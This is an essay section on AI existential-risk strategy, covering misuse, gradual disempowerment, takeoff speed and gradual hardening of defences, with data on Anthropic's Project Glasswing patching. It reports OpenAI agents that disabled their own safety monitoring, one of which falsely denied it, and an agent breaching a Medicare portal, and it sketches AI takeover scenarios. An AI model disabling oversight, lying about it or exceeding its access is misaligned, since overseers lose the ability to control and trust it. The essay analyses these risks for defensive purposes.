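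The physicist Michael Nielsen is more concerned about what owners of AI systems might ask for. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) imagines a member of a doomsday cult asking a superintelligence for a virus that spreads like measles, kills like Ebola and is infectious before it causes symptoms. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, had chemical and biological weapons programmes. Nielsen writes that many other groups hoping to cause an apocalypse have been less competent than Aum, and fears that superintelligence could supply the competence they lack.

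Most companies would train their AI to refuse such a request. Nielsen thinks this protection can't last, because armies will want AIs without such limits and other people will remove the limits. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an openly available model much more helpful to somebody trying to obtain a pandemic virus. Nielsen also fears that alignment research brings the danger sooner by turning AI into a product people want to buy.

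Nielsen rejects the label "misuse" for his argument. He thinks the underlying problem is the power that superintelligence confers, whether a person or an escaped machine uses it. He asks whether there is a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and easily made technology that could kill nearly everyone. Nobody knows of one. If one exists, a world with millions of obedient superintelligences will probably find it, and defenders will need a defence ready.

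People have usually dealt with new technologies by fixing problems as they appeared. Nielsen expects this to work for a while longer, but he doubts it will keep working if discoveries come much faster than institutions can change. Yudkowsky has the same worry about speed, and it doesn't depend on misalignment.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower danger that could arise without anyone asking for anything harmful. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does more of the work, a government could raise most of its revenue from AI companies and police the streets with machines. It would then have much less reason to care what its citizens thought.

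Each step in handing work over to AI could be legal and sensible. A company that kept human managers would lose to one that replaced them, and a country that refused to automate its army would feel unsafe. The changes would also reinforce each other, since companies with few employees could use their wealth to influence laws and the media. People might end up unable to reverse the changes, even though no AI had disobeyed anyone.

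Defensive AIs can't do much about a gradual handover of decisions to AI, because there is no attack to repel. Having many competing owners may even make the problem worse, since competition pushes each of them to hand over more decisions. People would still have votes and property for some time, and could use them to demand a share of the wealth and limits on automation. It is hard to say whether they would act before they lost their influence. But the process would take years at least, which would give people more chances to respond than a sudden takeover would.

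### How small the gaps have to be

Defence by many AI systems clearly doesn't require a pivotal act, such as burning GPUs or imposing a worldwide ban. It does require many actors to have aligned AIs nearly as strong as the best ones. Alignment methods therefore have to work on systems close to the frontier, and most of the companies that build such systems have to use them.

Making strong AI widely available creates more defenders, but it also increases the number of people who could remove an AI's safeguards or train it further until it became dangerous. Companies could reduce this risk by renting out their systems without releasing the trained parameters, though a thief or a rival developer could still undo some of the benefit.

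How far ahead the strongest system can get depends on takeoff speed, meaning how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Suppose, to simplify, that the amount of useful work an AI can do with a given set of computers doubles at a steady rate. The leader's advantage over a follower is then:

| Time for AI's useful work to double | Follower three months behind | Follower ten months behind |
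|---|---|---|
| One year | 1.2 times | 1.8 times |
| Three months | 2 times | 10 times |
| One month | 8 times | about 1,000 times |

If they cooperated and quantity could replace quality, twenty followers with as many computers each as the leader could together make up for an eightfold advantage, but not a thousandfold one. Quantity may not be a good substitute for quality, though, since a thousand average chess players who vote on each move will still lose to a grandmaster.

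The lags measured in 2026 would therefore do no harm in a slow takeoff, but they would decide the outcome of a fast one. If the leader's newest system is misaligned, the defenders have to stop it with older models. A few weeks of very rapid progress inside one company could leave everyone else's AI too weak to help, however many copies there were.

This makes the doom argument depend on items 1 to 3, which don't mention a pivotal act. If AI quickly surpasses human level and a single system can then gain overwhelming power by itself, humanity can't recover from the first serious failure. If AI improves slowly enough, and defenders block the easy ways to cause mass death in time, a misaligned system could face opponents about as strong as itself and fail without ending the world.

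## Gradual hardening of the world

Defenders can block the easy ways to cause mass death before anyone attacks. They can fix software, screen DNA orders and stockpile masks now, and do a little more each year. If this is enough, people can make the world safe gradually, without a pivotal act.

The plan relies on the order in which abilities spread. A new ability, such as finding serious software flaws automatically, appears first at one or two developers because only the most expensive systems have it. Cheaper systems catch up months or years later. In the meantime, people know roughly what is coming and can prepare, and alignment researchers can study a strong system before many groups have one.

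### Adaptation buffers

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) gave an early version of the argument. They distinguish controlling AI, by limiting which systems exist and who can use them, from adapting to it, by accepting that it will spread and reducing the harm. Climate policy is similarly divided between cutting emissions and preparing for a warmer world. Bernardi and colleagues expect control to get harder as training gets cheaper.

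Adaptation can work at several points. Governments can deter hackers from attacking a power grid by agreeing to prosecute them wherever they live. Engineers can fix the grid's software so that an attack fails, and hospitals can install backup generators in case it succeeds. Unlike the other measures, the generators help however the attacker got in. But nobody can recover from extinction, so measures that help people recover are useful only against attacks that stop short of it.

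In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls the time before an AI ability spreads an "adaptation buffer". She is replying to people who want to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists indefinitely. She argues that governments can keep track of the few companies with the most advanced systems, but that any given level of ability soon becomes too cheap to reach for governments to contain it. She compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps shrinking. Inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium.

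Toner suggests lengthening the buffer at both ends. Developers can delay the spread of an ability, for instance by giving a system to a few trusted users first and to others later (staged release). Researchers can also forecast an ability earlier, so that preparations start sooner. When she wrote, Toner thought AI that could help novices make known pathogens was already foreseeable, and that work on defences should therefore begin.

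She limits the argument to misuse and says she is much less confident that adaptation would help against AI takeover. The limit is justified because a buffer begins when the first developer has a new ability. It protects people from everyone who gets the ability later, but not from the first developer's own system. If that system is misaligned, the world must already have hardened against it, using what people learned from weaker systems.

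### Finishing in time

Each round of hardening therefore has to finish before the ability spreads, and it has to cover the threats that come next as well as those that exist now.

The first condition is stricter than it looks because rounds can overlap. Suppose, using invented figures, that an ability takes seven months to spread, defenders need five months to prepare for it, and a new ability appears every three months. If the same people have to deal with each ability in turn, they finish the first round two months early, the second just in time, the third two months late and the fourth four months late, and they keep falling further behind. So defenders have to work as fast as new dangers appear, however long each buffer is.

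Missing a deadline for hardening isn't always fatal. If a new AI ability lets criminals rob banks, the banks lose money and then improve their security. Late hardening leads to the end of the world only if the ability is enough for a takeover or a mass killing, so defenders have a reason to start with abilities of that kind.

### Mythos Preview and the time it takes to patch

Defenders got a head start on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, and withheld it from the public. The organisations were to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had anything similar. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), no company had safeguards strong enough to stop people from misusing such a model. People can use the same skill to find flaws whether they want to repair or exploit them, much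 as item 8 of Yudkowsky's list would lead us to expect.

In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other developers would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. Later in the year, Epoch AI measured open-weight models as six to seven months behind in hacking.

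Two hundred days is plenty of time to deal with a single flaw. Anthropic reports that a patch for a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to produce on average, and users then have to install it. Verizon's 2025 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations took a median of 32 days to deal fully with known flaws in equipment such as VPN gateways, which sit between a company's network and the internet. Together, these steps take about 46 days, which leaves roughly five months. But both figures understate how long defenders take, because the two-week average probably leaves out flaws that nobody has fixed yet, and Verizon found that organisations had fully dealt with only about 54 percent of the flaws it studied.

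Fixing flaws becomes harder when thousands arrive at once. By 22 May, Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and which often depend on volunteers. The model flagged 6,202 flaws as serious. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 62 percent as serious. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down.

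The backlog then grew. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings of every severity on Anthropic's public list by early November, with 217 marked as fixed. Since September, the company had added nearly 12,000 findings and recorded 15 fixes. At the average rate since April, about 31 fixes a month, clearing the list would take almost a century, even after removing duplicates and withdrawn reports. But some findings don't need fixing. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports didn't describe vulnerabilities.

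These numbers understate the programme's results. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that outsiders can measure only the open-source part, and that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco patch their own products without appearing on the list. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser while testing the model. Customers of a separate Anthropic product, which uses a weaker public model, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic says they were fast largely because they were repairing their own code.

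Defenders gained from the gated release, mainly where one organisation could find a flaw, write the fix and deliver it. Elsewhere, they spent much of the interval compiling a long list of flaws to repair. In *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, Todd reports that Anthropic reorganised access into three tiers in October and that experts still considered repair the bottleneck. Wider access to a model that finds flaws does little to help volunteers who already lack the time to handle the reports they have.

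It is also unclear how much of the gain came from Mythos Preview in particular. The security expert Bruce Schneier denies that it finds flaws better than other models. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he also complains that the company withholds the details needed to check its claims. Anthropic cites outside tests in which the model outperformed its rivals, including one by the UK AI Security Institute in which it was the first to complete two simulated multistep attacks. Both could be right, since carrying out an attack takes more than finding a flaw. But if ordinary models could find most of the flaws, attackers could have found them too, and restricting access to Mythos Preview protected less than it seemed to.

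By October the buffer had nearly run out, because GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that turned published Firefox fixes into attacks, was only slightly behind Mythos Preview in hacking. If a fix takes a month to reach users, attackers can therefore use it to work out where to strike during that month. VulnCheck had found evidence of attackers exploiting only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. This is mildly reassuring, but attackers had only just begun to get tools this strong.

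### Failures that killed nobody

People can also harden the world by learning from accidents, if they hear about them. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026) reports that by 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its AI agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. In June one of its agents breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government didn't hear about it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) quotes the prime minister, who called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable".

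OpenAI published many cases, which counts against the bleakest view, that companies hide every warning until it is too late. But hacking ability takes about six months to reach open-weight models, so a government that learns of a weakness after three months has lost about half its time to fix it. Other governments with similar portals have lost at least as much.

The published list also contains only failures that somebody noticed. On 20 October, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied it. According to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026), the company thought the behavior might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. Engineers can switch a monitor back on in minutes and make it harder to disable, but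 they can't remove the cause until they know what it is. A later model with the same tendency might weaken monitoring without leaving a trace.

Governments also reacted, but slowly. Australia was planning stricter rules by November. In the United States, most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, long enough for hacking ability to spread two or three times over. The illustrative model of proliferation unrealistically assumed that nobody reacts to near-disasters. In 2026 people did react, but mostly after the agents that caused the trouble had been running for months, and while companies were already building the next generation of agents.

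### Preparing for the wrong system

A pessimist can accept all of this and answer that hardening against today's AI won't stop a much stronger one. Yudkowsky's nanotechnology story in item 2 is a good test of that objection. Companies that screen DNA orders mostly look for sequences resembling known pathogens, and the parts of a nanotechnology factory might resemble none of them. Checking who is ordering, and why, would have a better chance of catching the order, but the buyer might be a respectable chemist who gives an honest explanation and doesn't know they are helping the AI.

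If AI improves suddenly, there may not be time to deploy defences that would otherwise have worked. An ordinary software flaw takes about 46 days to repair, by the figures above. If a company's internal system went from useful to overwhelming in three weeks, many known flaws would still be unfixed. Secrecy could leave even less time, because outsiders can't prepare for an ability they don't know an unreleased model has.

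The usual answer is that hardening raises the level of ability an AI needs to take over. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, makes this case in the most detail. He had promoted defensive technology in an essay, *My techno-optimism*, which Fortune (2023) presents as a response to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen. Buterin favours tools that protect people without putting a single authority in charge.

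In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin criticises a widely read scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In one of its endings, an AI secretly infects almost everyone with engineered germs in 2030 and then triggers them with a chemical spray. Buterin objects that the leading AI gains almost unlimited powers while everyone else's defences barely improve. The scenario also has people curing cancer and ageing by 2029, and he thinks a world that can do that would have much better protection against disease.

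In his sketch of that protection, cleaner indoor air might cut the spread of an airborne disease fourfold, telling people within hours that they are infected might cut it threefold, and strengthening the immune system in the airways might cut it by a factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these make an 18-fold reduction. Measles is among the most contagious diseases known, and one patient infects about 15 others where nobody is immune. The reduction would bring that number below one, so an outbreak would die out.

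But this works only if nearly everyone has the protection. Suppose each measure reaches a random half of the population and reduces spread only there. The three factors fall to about 1.6, 1.5 and 1.2, which multiply to less than 3, so each patient still infects about five others. This is a problem for gradual hardening generally, because half of the effort provides much less than half of the safety, and a government may pay for years before it sees most of the benefit.

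Buterin argues that even if people weren't sure to win such a war, a good chance of the attack partly failing could deter an AI that already had a comfortable position to lose. He also thinks software security favours defenders in the long run, because a developer with a good enough bug-finder can fix a program before releasing it. He adds that a hundred million superintelligent copies should be able to write safe code, which is a fair point provided that some of them work for the defenders.

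Buterin sets three conditions for success. The strongest AI must not control all the world's police and other physical defences, must not be able to hack them all at once, and must not dominate information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves. He concedes that defence becomes unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead. A reply in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* objects that the best AIs in the scenario have formed a coalition and would also be designing the air filters and vaccines, so they could design bad ones. Buterin would have to answer that people should keep the second-best AI close behind the best and out of any such coalition, which raises all the difficulties of defence by many AI systems again.

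Still, hardening can at least delay the point at which an AI could take over. Suppose a takeover needs 10 more points of capability than the best AI has, and the best AI gains 4 points a year. Without hardening, the gap closes in two and a half years. If hardening raises the requirement by 3 points a year, the gap takes ten years to close, and at 4 points a year it never closes. But a sudden gain of 10 points would close the gap at once in all three cases.

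### Speed decides

Eli Tyre, a writer on AI strategy, describes a gradual alternative to drastic measures, in which people might gain a little more time or safety at each step and use it to reach the next. Tyre compares this to the old hope that medicine might one day add more than a year to people's remaining lives every year, so that nobody would need a single cure for death. But Tyre thinks that the sharper the takeoff, the less small improvements can achieve and the more a good outcome depends on pivotal acts. Tyre also asks whether any set of small steps could add up to a large enough change if takeoff were sharp, and leaves the question open.

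In the comments on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Rob Bensinger, who expects a sudden AGI, compares a pivotal act to a particular key for a particular lock. If the comparison is right, small improvements may not add up, because several keys that almost fit still won't open the lock. Small improvements do add up in software security, where every repaired flaw leaves an attacker with one fewer to exploit. They might not in alignment, where a method that makes an AI behave well in 99 percent of situations could be useless if the remaining one percent is the moment when the AI could seize power.

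In 2026, hacking ability spread over months, slowly enough for gradual measures to do some good. That pace is weak evidence of what will happen once AI does most AI research.

If progress stays that gradual and defenders keep up, the items on Yudkowsky's list fare very differently:

| Effect of successful hardening | Items |
|---|---|
| Removed | 6, 7; the claims about pivotal acts in 11 and 30 |
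| Delayed | 2–5, 9, 10, 12–14 |
| Untouched | 1, 8, 15–29, 31–36; the rest of 11 and 30 |

If the world hardens gradually, items 6 and 7 no longer apply, because no single act has to save it. The items in the second row describe what happens once an AI can kill everybody, or once many groups can build one that could. Hardening could delay that point indefinitely, but only while defences improve at least as fast as AI does. In item 13, for example, Yudkowsky argues that many alignment problems won't appear until systems are dangerous. In a hardened world, those problems could appear in a system that is very capable but still unable to defeat humanity, so people could study them.

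Hardening the world does not make an AI want what its makers intended. Item 16, on training that produces the wrong goal, and item 23, on systems that resist being switched off, still apply however good the defences are. Item 15 is a bigger problem for hardening, because Yudkowsky predicts fast gains in ability that break many safety measures at once. If he is right, the problems that hardening had delayed will all arise together. Even if he is wrong, a world that improves its defences without solving alignment has to keep ahead of increasingly capable systems that would harm it if they could.
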